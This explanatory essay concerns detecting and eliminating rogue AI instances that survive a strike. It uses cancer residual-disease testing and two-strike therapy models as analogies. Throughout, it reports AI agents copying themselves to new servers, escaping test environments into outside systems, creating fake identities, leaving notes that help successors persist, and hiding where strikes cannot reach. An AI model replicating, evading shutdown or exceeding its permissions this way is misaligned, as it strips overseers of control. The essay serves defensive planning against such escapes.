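# Detecting surviving rogue AI instances after a strike

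## What a strike leaves behind and what there is to count

A rogue AI instance is a running AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. A strike is a coordinated attempt to disable many such instances at once, for example by closing the accounts through which they rent computers. A strike may destroy most of the instances and still miss a few. The defenders then have to work out whether anything survived, how much, where, and whether a second strike would destroy the rest. Oncologists face the same kind of problem after treatment, when too few cancer cells remain for a scan to show, and ecologists face it when they look for a species so rare that nobody sees it. As of mid-October 2026, nobody had publicly reported a population of AI systems that kept itself going outside human control, though developers had found their agents inside computer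 systems that the agents had no permission to enter.

Many people use "rogue" more broadly than this. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, applies the word to any system responsible for a loss of control, meaning that it operates outside human control and in ways its developers or users did not intend. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who traced a fleet of misbehaving agents to a cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent, uses it in Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* for an agent that acts outside the bounds of its task. The Tencent agents were rogue by her definition but probably not by the narrower one, since they came from evaluations that somebody was running and could presumably stop. The narrower sense fits this problem better because nobody needs a strike against a program that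 its owner can switch off. It still covers a stolen copy directed by a thief.

### Kinds of strike

Closing an account with a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, stops whatever runs on that account. Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords and access keys that let an instance log in to a machine or send requests to a model. Cleaning a machine means wiping it, or at least removing the intruding software and the model's weights, the large file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Disrupting a network cuts the connections between machines.

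These measures probably leave different things behind, judging from how they work, since nobody has yet had to carry out such a strike. Closing an account does not affect copies stored with another company. Revoking a key keeps an instance from logging in again, but a program already running on the machine may never need to. Cleaning a machine removes what is on it, but anyone who still holds a valid login can put it back. Cutting the network isolates the machines but changes nothing on them.

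Vermeer examines the most drastic kinds of strike, considering only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. This excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, although he thinks these are likely to be critical. His three options are nuclear detonations in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground; a shutdown of the internet; and AI tools that either crowd the rogue AI out of its computing resources or find and delete it. He finds none of them reliable. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 150 detonations, ordinary building materials would shield much of the equipment, and the AI might come back from backups.

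His most important conclusion for counting survivors is that an internet shutdown would contain the rogue AI without eradicating it, and that people would have to organise the eradication without the internet. Presumably they would also have to search without it, so the measure that best stops survivors from spreading would disable most of the tools for finding them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, which suggests targeting accounts, keys and machines.

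### Four things that can remain

"How many are left?" has no single answer, because the things that can survive a strike differ in kind.

| What remains | What it consists of | What it lacks before it can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | A model loaded in memory, with the program that lets it act | More computing power |
| Dormant copy | Stored weights, with or without the software to run them | A machine, and something or someone to start it |
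| Agent on a hosted model | A program and some text files that send requests to a model on another company's computers | Continued access to that model or a similar one |
| Foothold | A stolen login, hidden access to a machine, notes for later instances | An instance to make use of it |

Surviving instances can differ greatly in size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at the research group Palisade Research in which models copied themselves from one machine to another. The largest model's weights came to about 119 gigabytes. The essay *personality self replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw, which are defined by a small set of text files and run on a model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent only has to copy the text files, but it depends more on outside resources. It should therefore be easy to overlook and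 comparatively easy to stop by cutting off its access to the model, provided that the company hosting the model can tell which of its customers to cut off.

Notes may speed up recovery, even though they look like the least important of the four kinds of remnant. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that, in tests Anthropic published in October 2026, instances of a small model read notes left by their predecessors, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Defenders who delete every instance but miss the notes would then face a more competent population if one started again.

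Suppose defenders find one weight file on a shared disk, three servers that have loaded the model from it, and forty agent processes, each a separate program with its own task, that send requests to those servers. The population is 1, 3 or 40, depending on whether they count files, servers or agents. Forty is the right number for judging how much the system can do at once. But if a strike kills 39 of the forty agents, its success rate by that count is 97.5%, yet the last agent can start 39 more immediately because the servers are still there. If a strike removes all the agents and servers but misses the file, no instances are running, but a dormant copy remains.

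Regrowth depends on how many components could each restart the whole system if everything else were gone. In the example there are at most four, the three servers and the file. Each server already holds the model in memory and would keep working without the file. The file could restart the system without the servers only if something remained to load it elsewhere. The forty agents don't add to the total as long as they all depend on those three servers. Of the simple counts, the number of servers is therefore closest to this total.

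A single instance can run across several machines, though, so counting machines does not always give the number of instances. *The AI That Refuses to Die*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, reports that researchers in one of Anthropic's experiments divided a single model of 26 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) among fifteen cheap Android TV boxes. Those fifteen boxes make up one instance, and losing any one of them might stop it unless the system has built-in redundancy.

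Openly published models complicate the count of dormant copies. In a minority of successful runs at Palisade, the agent downloaded the weights from a public repository, unprompted, instead of copying them from its own machine. A spare copy of such a model always exists where no strike will reach it, so counting weight files is largely pointless. Recovery is limited instead by machines, logins and surviving agent programs. If the developer keeps the weights secret, however, every stolen weight file needs to be counted.

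Counting survivors in the wrong unit would distort the timetable for a second strike, but mistaking one survivor for none is much worse because defenders would not strike again at all. If a population doubles at a steady rate, one that starts from forty is log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 doublings ahead of one that starts from a single survivor. Anthropic projects, according to Digital Trends, that self-replicating models would at first double in about a day. If that forecast is right, a fortyfold counting error would shift the timetable by about five days.

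### What has happened so far

The idea of a self-sustaining AI population came before any evidence for it. In November 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out a "rogue replication threat model" that treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* later split the ability to replicate into four parts that could be tested: obtaining a model's weights, deploying copies on new computers, obtaining the money or computing power to run them, and persistence, which means keeping hold of those computers and staying out of human control for long periods. The best of the seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest versions. The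 models could not pass an identity check and had trouble setting up lasting deployments. The institute claimed only that a model unable to do these tasks probably could not replicate, and left open whether a model that could do them all would manage the whole sequence.

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a particular server and install a complete working copy of a model there, and they counted a run as a success when the copy answered requests. The openly published Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models, whose weights are held by their developers, copied a Qwen model instead, so their results measure skill at installing a replica, not whether they could take their own weights. The paper's headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column of the table includes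 them.

| Model | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

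Copies could also make copies. When the team started the larger Qwen model from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, it produced a working copy on a second target in 9% of runs, and on a third in 6% of the runs without a refusal. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help before the researchers stopped it.

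Estimates of regrowth should include refusals, because a copy that refuses to replicate is still running but does not multiply. At the third target, 327 of 421 runs ended in refusal and 6 (1.4%) produced a working copy. A population grows only if each copy makes more than one successor on average before it is removed. At a 1.4% success rate, a copy would need about 70 attempts to replace itself, compared with about 11 at 9%.

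The test setting also made the agents' task easier. Each target had a single deliberate weakness, login details within reach and none of the defences that a real company would have, and the prompt named the target. The machines had the expensive graphics processors that large models need. Few servers on the internet have them, and the researchers think that finding reachable, vulnerable ones is likely to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The agents replicated because the prompt told them to. The paper cites UK AISI's December 2025 report that no model in AISI's evaluations had tried to replicate spontaneously.

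Anthropic's October study weakens the argument that survivors could hide only where the big processors are. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), the company found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks of replication but struggled to complete the process reliably. It expects them to reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, and he is right that a slow model on cheap televisions is no emergency. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable to consider but warned against reading it as a prediction.

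Outside the laboratory, AI agents have broken into systems and escaped containment, but neither amounts to establishing a surviving population. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reviews three cases from July and August. OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days inside Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models reached the live systems of three organisations during evaluations. Agents under test at UK AISI created fake identities to push malicious code into an open-source project. IST judges that the agents in all three cases seem to have been pursuing the task at hand rather than any broader goal.

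A breakout of this kind ends when the developer stops the model. A self-sustaining escape would need copies on machines the developer can't reach, a supply of computing power, and replication fast enough to replace losses. Sourbut (2026) makes much the same distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. On 9 October, he classed breaking in and breaking out as having already happened, and full escape as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

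The first counts in these incidents came out low. Nolan (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, that outside researchers had found at least twelve more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached. According to Mint, the group that found the Tencent fleet told the public to expect "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet". A tally of known cases can't show whether the group is right unless we also have some idea of how good the searches were.

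### How good a search is

Suppose ten of 1,000 rented servers hold one survivor each, and the defenders get permission to examine 800 of the servers. Their coverage, the share of all possible hiding places that they search, is 80%. If a server holds a survivor, their test finds it nine times in ten, so the detection probability is 0.9. On average, the search finds 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2 survivors and misses 2.8. Of those 2.8, 2 are on servers that nobody examined and 0.8 are on examined servers where the test failed to detect them. All are false negatives, meaning targets that are present but missed, and the defenders can't tell from the results alone which kind they are.

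If the test also raises an alarm on one clean server in a hundred, that adds about eight false positives (alarms where no target is present), so roughly half of the fifteen alarms are wrong.

The detection limit is the smallest population that a search will detect with a stated probability, usually 95%. In this example, the search has a 72% chance of finding a lone survivor and a 28% chance of missing it. If survivors land on servers independently, the chance of missing all of them is 0.28 raised to the power of the number of survivors, or about 8% for two and 2% for three. The detection limit is therefore three. A search that finds nothing is good evidence against three or more survivors but rather weak evidence against one, and one may be enough for the population to regrow.

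It is optimistic to assume that the survivors' locations are independent of one another. Suppose the 200 unexamined servers all belong to one provider that refused to cooperate, and the survivors are all on a single provider's servers because they spread from a common source. If there is a one in five chance that the survivors' provider is the one that refused, the chance of missing every survivor is at least 20%, however many there are and however good the test is.

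## When the second strike has to come

If defenders wait to strike again until a search finds survivors, those survivors have time to multiply. Oncologists face a similar choice when a treatment works well at first but rarely cures. They usually continue with the same drug until the tumour visibly regrows, then change to another. By that time the surviving cells are numerous again, and most resist the first drug.

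*First Strike–Second Strike Strategies in Metastatic Cancer* (Gatenby, Zhang and Brown, 2019) proposed changing drugs much sooner. Oncologists now call the idea extinction therapy. A first treatment shrinks the tumour, and a different one follows while the tumour is still small. Neither treatment needs to be able to cure the patient on its own. The proposal draws on how species die out. By 1870 hunting and settlement had reduced the heath hen, a bird once common on the east coast of North America, to 50 individuals on the island of Martha's Vineyard. Local people protected them, and their number rose to about 2,000 by 1915. A fire, several harsh winters and a poultry disease followed, all of which the original population would have withstood, and the last bird died in 1932.

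In extinction therapy, doctors stop a drug that is still working and switch to another when no tumour is visible, so they can't see whether the new drug is working. They already do this in some diseases, including childhood leukaemia. When children with localised osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, had only surgery, about 80% developed lethal metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body) within two years. Chemotherapy after the operation cut this to as little as 10%. So attacking a remnant that nobody can see can help, although these figures compare treatment with no treatment and don't show when to attack.

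The removal of feral goats from the Galápagos Islands is closer to the defenders' problem, because the surviving goats hid. Gatenby, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues describe the campaign in *Eradicating Metastatic Cancer and the Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Anthropocene Extinctions* (2020). Sharpshooters in trucks and helicopters killed about 90% of a population of at least 140,000. The rest became impossible to catch, perhaps because they had learned to flee the noise, and began to breed. Rangers then released sterilised females fitted with radio transmitters. These females joined the remaining groups and led the hunters to them, and the last goats were gone by 2005. The second strike succeeded because it used a new way of searching, which would have been impractical while there were still goats everywhere.

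### A model of two strikes

*Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy* (Patil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out when the second treatment should start. The model has four types of cell. S cells are sensitive to both treatments, R1 cells resist only the first, R2 cells resist only the second, and R1,2 cells resist both. By default, the tumour starts with a million S cells, 100 R1 cells, 100 R2 cells and no R1,2 cells. Sensitive cells divide about once a day, resistance halves that rate, and each treatment kills the cells that don't resist it at a rate of 2 per day. In each cell, resistance to a given treatment arises at a rate of 2.5 in a million per day.

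The first treatment starts at time 0 and the second replaces it at time τ. Under the first treatment the S and R2 cells die off while the R1 cells multiply, so the total falls to a minimum, the nadir, and then rises. After the switch the R1 cells die too, and only cells that resist the second treatment can regrow the tumour. The probability that the tumour dies out is

$$P_E(\tau)=\exp\left\{-\pi_e\left[R_2(\tau)+\int_0^{\tau}(\mu_2R_1+\mu_1R_2)\,dt+\mu_2\int_{\tau}^{\infty}(S+R_1)\,dt\right]\right\}$$

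The bracket is the expected number of founders, meaning cells that could each start a regrowth despite the second treatment. R2(τ) is the number of living cells at the switch that resist only the second treatment. The first integral counts the doubly resistant cells that arise before the switch, when an R1 cell acquires resistance to the second treatment (at rate μ2) or an R2 cell acquires resistance to the first (at rate μ1). The second integral counts the founders that arise after the switch, while the remaining S and R1 cells are dying but can still mutate.

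A single founder may die by chance before it has many descendants, so the model multiplies the bracket by πe, the probability that one founder's line survives. The exponential comes from assuming that the number of successful founders follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare independent events. With an average of m successful founders, the chance of none is e⁻ᵐ. A 95% chance of extinction therefore requires m to be about 0.05, or an average of one successful founder per twenty tumours.

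### Slightly late is better than slightly early

If nothing limits the tumour's growth, the equations have an exact solution. With Patil and colleagues' default values, it gives the following numbers of founders.

| Second treatment starts | Cells in the tumour | Resist the second treatment at the switch | Doubly resistant, arose before the switch | Arise after the switch | Expected founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
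| Day 4.2, shrinking | 10,000 | 0.155 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.18 |
| Day 6.8, nadir | 2,100 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Day 11.5, regrowing | 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.062 | 0.016 | 0.078 |
| Day 23, back to original size | 1,000,000 | 0.000 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 7.8 |

Even if every founder took hold, the chance of extinction would be 98% at the nadir. For a tumour of 10,000 cells, it would be 84% while the tumour was shrinking and 93% while it was regrowing. By day 23, the chance would be 0.04%.

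The table also shows why switching treatments late works better than switching early. On day 4.2 most of the danger comes from R2 cells, which the first treatment has not yet finished killing. A few more days of the first treatment remove nearly all of them. Doubly resistant cells accumulate during those days, but more slowly than the R2 cells disappear. Patil and colleagues confirmed the pattern with simulations in which cells divided, mutated and died at random. The best time to switch was close to the nadir, sometimes just before it and sometimes just after. Switching somewhat after the nadir usually worked better than switching before it at the same tumour size. This advantage disappeared when they removed the R2 cells from the starting population. Doctors probably could not detect the tumour at the nadir, and the researchers warn against waiting until they can.

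Two strikes are less likely to eliminate a larger tumour. A tumour a hundred times larger starts with a hundred times as many cells of each resistant type, so about 1.8 founders are expected even at the nadir. Patil and colleagues found that above 10⁸ starting cells the probability of extinction never exceeds 0.4. For a 95% chance of extinction, the tumour must start with no more than about 7 million cells. A single treatment would need a tumour at least a thousand times smaller than that. A gram of tumour can hold up to a billion cells, according to Gatenby and colleagues, and many metastatic cancers weigh well over 100 grams in total, so in this model two strikes would rarely cure advanced disease. The model deliberately uses a high estimate of how many resistant cells there are at the start, and further strikes should help.

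In 2020 Gatenby and colleagues advised switching treatments earlier, while the tumour was still shrinking. In their simulations, a single second treatment that killed just 20% of the cells eliminated the tumour in every run when it came between the start of the decline and the nadir, the point at which the tumour was smallest. It only delayed relapse when it came near the nadir, and did almost nothing afterwards.

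The disagreement comes mostly from an assumption about small populations. The 2020 simulations include a strong Allee effect: cells multiply more slowly when there are few of them, and below a certain number the population shrinks by itself. In those simulations the first treatment, which continues after the second strike, brings the tumour close to that number, so a small second strike is enough to take it below. Patil and colleagues argue that without the Allee effect, killing 20% of the cells would hardly matter unless the tumour was already about to die out.

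Robert Gatenby and Joel Brown, two of the researchers behind the 2020 advice, have since co-authored *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* (Dabi, Brown and colleagues, 2026). In its simulations, which had no Allee effect, the second strike still worked best at the nadir or shortly after it. The probability of extinction was above 90% if the second strike came when the tumour had grown 10% from its minimum, and about 80% at 150% growth.

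All of this evidence on timing comes from models. Patil and colleagues list three small clinical trials of the strategy, all under way when their paper appeared in November 2025:

- NCT04388839, in metastatic rhabdomyosarcoma (a cancer of soft tissue), uses conventional chemotherapy. It began recruiting in 2020 and was due to run until 2026.
- NCT05189457, in metastatic prostate cancer, uses drugs that exploit the cancer's dependence on hormones and was due to run from 2022 to 2027. It tracks the tumour through a protein in the blood, prostate-specific antigen.
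- NCT06409390, in metastatic breast cancer, uses targeted drugs and began in 2024.

Rhabdomyosarcoma is a sensible cancer to test the idea on. Chemotherapy removes all visible disease in more than 90% of patients with the type Gatenby and colleagues discuss, but the cancer returns in nearly all of them, usually within six to nine months.

### What the defenders have to measure

A total count of survivors is less useful than the probability that any of them can resist the second strike. Dabi and colleagues simulated tumours that grew from one cell to about a million, treated them with two drugs in turn, and varied the mutation rate and the time of the switch. They compared how well different quantities at the switch predicted extinction. Tumour size predicted it well, with a rank correlation of −0.85, where −1 would mean that extinction always became less likely as the tumour got larger. The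 probability that the tumour contained any cell resistant to the second drug predicted it almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.996.

When the researchers switched to the second drug at the best time and no cell resisted it, 99% of tumours died out. When resistant cells made up no more than a thousandth of the tumour, 6% died out, and when they made up more than that, none did. The researchers caution that their tumours were much smaller than real ones, so resistant cells could never be as rare as they might be in a patient. This limit probably matters less for a rogue AI population, where one resistant survivor among twenty is 5% of the total.

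Dabi and colleagues also simulated 50 patients, fixing each patient's history up to the switch and then running the second treatment 100 times. At one of the mutation rates they tested, switching at the nadir came within 3% of the best achievable result for about 70% of the patients. For others, switching then almost always failed because cells resistant to the second drug were still present. Continuing the first drug for at least one more cycle often removed those cells, and the chance of a cure rose sharply even though the tumour had begun to regrow.

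A model of antibiotic treatment supports the same conclusion. In *Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria*, Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues (2026) modeled alternating two drugs that slow bacterial growth. For a population of 97 bacteria, nearly all resistant only to the current drug, the next switch had about a 55% chance of causing extinction. Adding one bacterium that resisted both drugs reduced that chance to 26%. The result depends on a special condition, that resistance to one drug makes bacteria much more sensitive to the other, and it is unclear whether anything similar would be true of AI instances.

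If these results carry over, the defenders need to know when the population reaches its nadir and how many survivors would resist the second strike. Both are hard to measure. The defenders can recognise the nadir only once the population has started to grow again, and a 10% rise among twenty survivors is only two instances. For tumours, Patil and colleagues suggest measuring how fast the tumour shrinks under the first treatment, estimating the resistant share from genetic sequencing, and calculating when to switch. After a strike on AI instances, the defenders could similarly record which instances stopped, when, and after which measure, and closely examine any survivors they find. Examining only some of the survivors gives limited reassurance, because if one of twenty is resistant, a random sample of ten has an even chance of missing it.

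### The cost of waiting for detection

Suppose the first strike leaves twenty instances, whose number doubles every five days, and the defenders' search has a detection limit of 1,000 instances. The survivors need log₂(1,000/20) ≈ 5.6 doublings, or about 28 days, to reach that limit. If a second strike kills each instance independently with probability 0.99, the chance that it kills all N of them is 0.99ᴺ.

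| Days since the first strike | Instances | Chance that the second strike kills all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 82% |
| 5 | 40 | 67% |
| 10 | 80 | 45% |
| 15 | 160 | 20% |
| 20 | 320 | 4% |
| 28 | 1,000 | 0.004% |

The chance of destroying every instance drops to one half after about nine days, when there are 69 instances and the search is still far from finding them. To have an 82% chance of destroying all of 1,000 instances, the strike could miss only one in 5,000 on average, instead of one in 100. If the population doubled every day, as Anthropic projects self-replicating models would at first, the defenders would have less than six days before it reached 1,000 instances.

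The late strike would look like a success, killing 990 instances on average and leaving ten that would take another 33 days to become detectable. Defenders who kept to this cycle would strike about once a month with a 99% kill rate each time, but would almost never eliminate every instance.

The reason the strike misses one instance in a hundred also matters. If the misses are due to chance, the defenders can repeat the strike. Two strikes in quick succession would leave an average of 0.002 survivors out of twenty. But if an instance survives because it runs somewhere the strike can't reach, repeating the same strike achieves nothing, and the instance's copies may be just as well protected. The 0.99 figure is the same in both cases, so the defenders need to know what kind of survivors they have as well as how many.

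### What carries over to software

The calculation of when to strike again applies to anything that multiplies, but several of the cancer models' assumptions are doubtful for software. The most important of these is that no cell resists both treatments at the start. Patil and colleagues consider this reasonable for a tumour that grew from one sensitive cell, and say that extinction would otherwise be highly improbable. A rogue AI population could include a copy that resists both strikes from the beginning. If the defenders close cloud accounts and then clean compromised machines, a weight file on a disconnected disk survives both, whatever the timing. The defenders would have to find the file or make sure nothing remains that could load it.

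The advantage of striking slightly late may not carry over either. In cancer treatment, waiting helps because the first treatment goes on killing cells that the second would miss. Closing accounts would work like that only if the cloud companies kept finding and closing new ones. If the whole first strike is over in an hour and the survivors start copying themselves at once, the nadir comes within that hour, and waiting longer only gives them more time to multiply.

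Cells inherit resistance from their parent cell. Copies of an AI model inherit the same weights, which helps the defenders because a method that recognises one copy may recognise them all. The copies differ mainly in where they run and which logins they have, and a new copy may not share these with the instance that made it. But instances can leave notes for one another, so one that finds a way to survive could pass it on to instances that are not its descendants. The cell models do not include this kind of transfer. They also treat mutation as random, whereas an instance that noticed the first strike might deliberately prepare for the next, as the goats seem to have learned about helicopters.

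Defenders shouldn't assume that resistance slows an instance down. It could if the best-hidden copies run on slow machines, but a stolen login to a fast server lets an instance be both fast and well hidden. In Patil and colleagues' model, two strong treatments still work well when resistance doesn't slow growth, but weak treatments can't achieve a high probability of wiping out the population.

An Allee effect seems unlikely for most rogue instances because a single server with a working copy can run without others. The model divided among fifteen television boxes is an exception. Cells also sometimes die on their own, which helps a small tumour disappear, whereas a stored file can last for years. The 2020 advice to strike during the decline therefore applies less well to rogue instances than the later results do.

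Defenders may not need to strike in sequence at all. Dabi and colleagues found that giving both drugs together usually worked better than even a well-timed sequence, as long as no single mutation protected against both. When one mutation gave half-strength protection against each drug, the sequence had a 63% chance of causing extinction, compared with 10% for the combination at the same total dose. Doctors often can't combine drugs because the patient wouldn't tolerate it. Defenders with two measures that fail for different reasons, and whose combined side effects are bearable, probably have little reason to hold one back. Timing becomes critical when the second measure isn't ready or would do serious damage, as an internet shutdown would.

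The cancer models and the 28-day calculation assume fairly steady growth, but software can copy itself in bursts. In Palisade's demonstration, one model reached three more machines in under three hours, and a survivor might do nothing for weeks and then make dozens of copies in a day. Uneven copying does help the defenders in one way, because more survivors leave no copies at all for the same average growth. Patil and colleagues found that their formula underestimates the chance of extinction when numbers vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. But a population that doubles every five days on average could still pass 1,000 in the first week, so the time available for searching depends on the fastest growth the survivors could manage.

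## How oncologists test for cancer that survives treatment

*Circulating Tumor DNA-Guided Adjuvant and Post-Adjuvant Therapy in Resected Colorectal Cancer* (Koo, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026) puts the resolution of body scans at five to seven millimetres. At a billion cells per gram, a tumour five millimetres across holds about 65 million cells. Minimal residual disease (MRD) is cancer that remains after treatment in amounts too small to see on scans or under a microscope. Some papers expand the M as "measurable" or "molecular", with much the same meaning.

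MRD tests follow a similar routine in most cancers. A laboratory first identifies markers that distinguish the patient's cancer from healthy tissue, using a sample taken before treatment or a tumour removed by surgery. After treatment, it counts the cells or DNA fragments with those markers in the patient's marrow or blood and compares the count with the test's detection limit. Doctors repeat the test because a remnant too small to find in the first month may be large enough to detect by the fourth.

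### Counting marked cells

Many laboratories use flow cytometry to test for leukaemia and for myeloma, a cancer of the antibody-producing cells in the marrow. They stain the cells with fluorescent antibodies, each of which sticks to one kind of protein, then send the cells one at a time past a laser and record which colours each one gives off. Usually no single protein identifies a leukaemia cell, so laboratories look for abnormal combinations, as *Molecular Minimal Residual Disease Detection in Acute Myeloid Leukemia* explains. The standard European test for myeloma checks ten proteins.

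*Minimal Residual Disease in Multiple Myeloma* shows that much of the progress came from examining more cells. Older machines recorded 100,000 to 500,000 cells per test and could find one cancer cell in 10,000. Newer ones record 5 to 20 million and can find about one in a million.

Another method reads the genes for immune receptors, the proteins with which B and T cells recognise germs. Each of these white blood cells builds its receptor by cutting and rejoining stretches of DNA, so the sequence differs from cell to cell. If one such cell grows into a cancer, the cancer's cells carry its sequence. The laboratory finds the dominant sequence at diagnosis and later counts how often it still occurs. *Beyond the bone marrow* gives a detection limit of around one in 100,000 for sequencing in myeloma.

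Under the international definition described in *Advances in estimating plasma cells in bone marrow*, a myeloma patient is "MRD negative" only if a test found no cancer cells and could have detected one in 100,000 cells. A report that no rogue AI instances survived a strike would mean little without a similar figure for the search's sensitivity.

### The sampling limit

However good the laboratory is, it can't find a cell that isn't in the tube. Suppose a fraction f of the marrow cells carry the marker and the laboratory examines n cells. The chance that any one of them is unmarked is 1 − f, so the chance that all of them are is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᶠ when f is small. Therefore

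$$P(\text{at least one marked cell}) = 1-(1-f)^n \approx 1-e^{-nf}$$

For the chance of finding at least one marked cell to reach 95%, the number of cells tested (n) times the fraction that carry the marker (f) must be about 3. If one cell in a million carries the marker, the laboratory needs to test about 3 million cells. With only 1 million, the chance falls to 63%. The formula assumes that the marked cells are evenly mixed through the marrow, that the test recognises each one, and that no healthy cell looks marked.

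Laboratories guard against false positives by requiring more than one marked cell to report a detection, which makes the test less sensitive. *The Cytogenetic Profile of Primary and Secondary Plasma Cell Leukemia* describes blood tests on 161 people with newly diagnosed myeloma. The researchers examined at least six million cells per sample, and required 20 marked cells to report a detection and 50 to give a number. Their typical detection limit was 3.5 cells per million.

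That limit falls short of 95% detection, because a sample that should contain 20 marked cells on average will contain 20 or more only about 53% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least 20, the average has to be about 28, which with six million cells means 4.6 per million. Finding one in a million under the same rule would take 28 million cells instead of 3 million. Published limits are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many cells the laboratory required and what chance of detection it aimed for.

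A patient can also test negative and still have many cancer cells. If a patient's marrow holds a trillion cells and one in a million is cancerous, it contains a million cancer cells.

### Marked DNA in the blood

Most solid tumours shed few whole cells into the blood, but their dying cells release DNA into it, called circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA). ctDNA is a small part of the loose DNA in plasma, the liquid part of blood. The fragments of loose DNA are typically about 166 letters long, and half of them disappear within an hour or two, according to Koo and colleagues. A blood sample therefore shows roughly what the tumour is doing that day.

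In a tumour-informed test, the laboratory sequences the removed tumour and some healthy tissue, and picks out mutations that only the tumour has. It then makes short pieces of DNA that bind to the regions containing those mutations, and uses them to pull matching fragments out of the patient's plasma for sequencing. The test in *Circulating Tumor DNA as a Marker of Recurrence Risk* tracks 50 to 200 mutations this way, in 30 to 60 nanograms of plasma DNA. Signatera, a commercial test that many of the trials used, tracks 16.

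The sampling limit is severe because one tube of blood contains so little DNA. A sample of roughly 20 nanograms holds 6,600 copies of the genome. If one copy in 100,000 carries the tumour's mutations, the sample contains an average of 6,600 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.066 fragments with any particular mutation, so a test for one mutation usually has nothing to find. Sequencing the same fragments more times doesn't change this, but testing for a second mutation helps because it lies on other fragments in the same tube. With m mutations, the expected number of mutant fragments is 0.066m.

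| Markers followed | Expected mutant fragments | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding two different markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | 6% | Impossible |
| 16 | 1.06 | 65% | 27% |
| 1,800 | 119 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The last column matters because a single detected mutation could be an error. *A clinician's handbook for using ctDNA throughout the patient journey* describes an early test that followed about 18 mutations and counted a sample as positive only if it contained at least two. At this concentration, such a rule would more than halve the chance of detection with 16 markers but barely reduce it with 1,800.

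In experiments, as in the arithmetic, tests that use more markers detect more cancer. *Impact of Circulating Tumor DNA–Based Detection of Molecular Residual Disease* cites a lung cancer study in which the detection rate fell from 94% to 58% when researchers used one marker instead of several on the same equipment. *Sensitive circulating tumor DNA–based residual disease detection in epithelial ovarian cancer* describes five women whose cancer had progressed even though a test with about 21 markers had found no tumour DNA in their blood after surgery. When researchers retested 14 samples from these women with 479 to 1,856 markers per patient, they found tumour DNA in 11. The positive sample with the lowest share of tumour DNA had 8 mutant fragments among 1.8 million. Because all five women were known to have relapsed, the experiment could not measure how often the larger test would raise a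 false alarm.

False alarms become the main difficulty as the number of markers grows. With 1,800 markers and 6,600 copies, the laboratory reads about 12 million fragments. If one reading in a million contains an error that looks like the tumour's mutation, the laboratory will count about 12 false fragments. That is tolerable at a tumour fraction of one in 100,000, when there are about 119 real ones. But at one in a million there would be only 12 real ones, and the laboratory could not easily tell that sample from a clean one.

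*Bridging horizons beyond CIRCULATE-Japan* (Hashimoto, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) reports a trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms in a test called Precise MRD. The test finds tumour DNA 95% of the time at one part in 50,000, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of clean samples. Detecting tumour DNA at parts per million brings slightly more false alarms. Mutations from the patient's own blood cells can also cause errors. Stem cells in the marrow pick up mutations with age and pass them to blood cells, which release the mutated DNA into plasma. Laboratories can sequence the white blood cells too and discard any mutation found in both those cells and the plasma.

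| Method | What the laboratory examines | Reported or expected detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| Older flow cytometry | 100,000 to 500,000 cells | 1 in 10,000 cells |
| Newer flow cytometry | 5 to 20 million cells | 1 in a million cells |
| Immune-receptor sequencing | DNA from marrow cells | About 1 in 100,000 cells |
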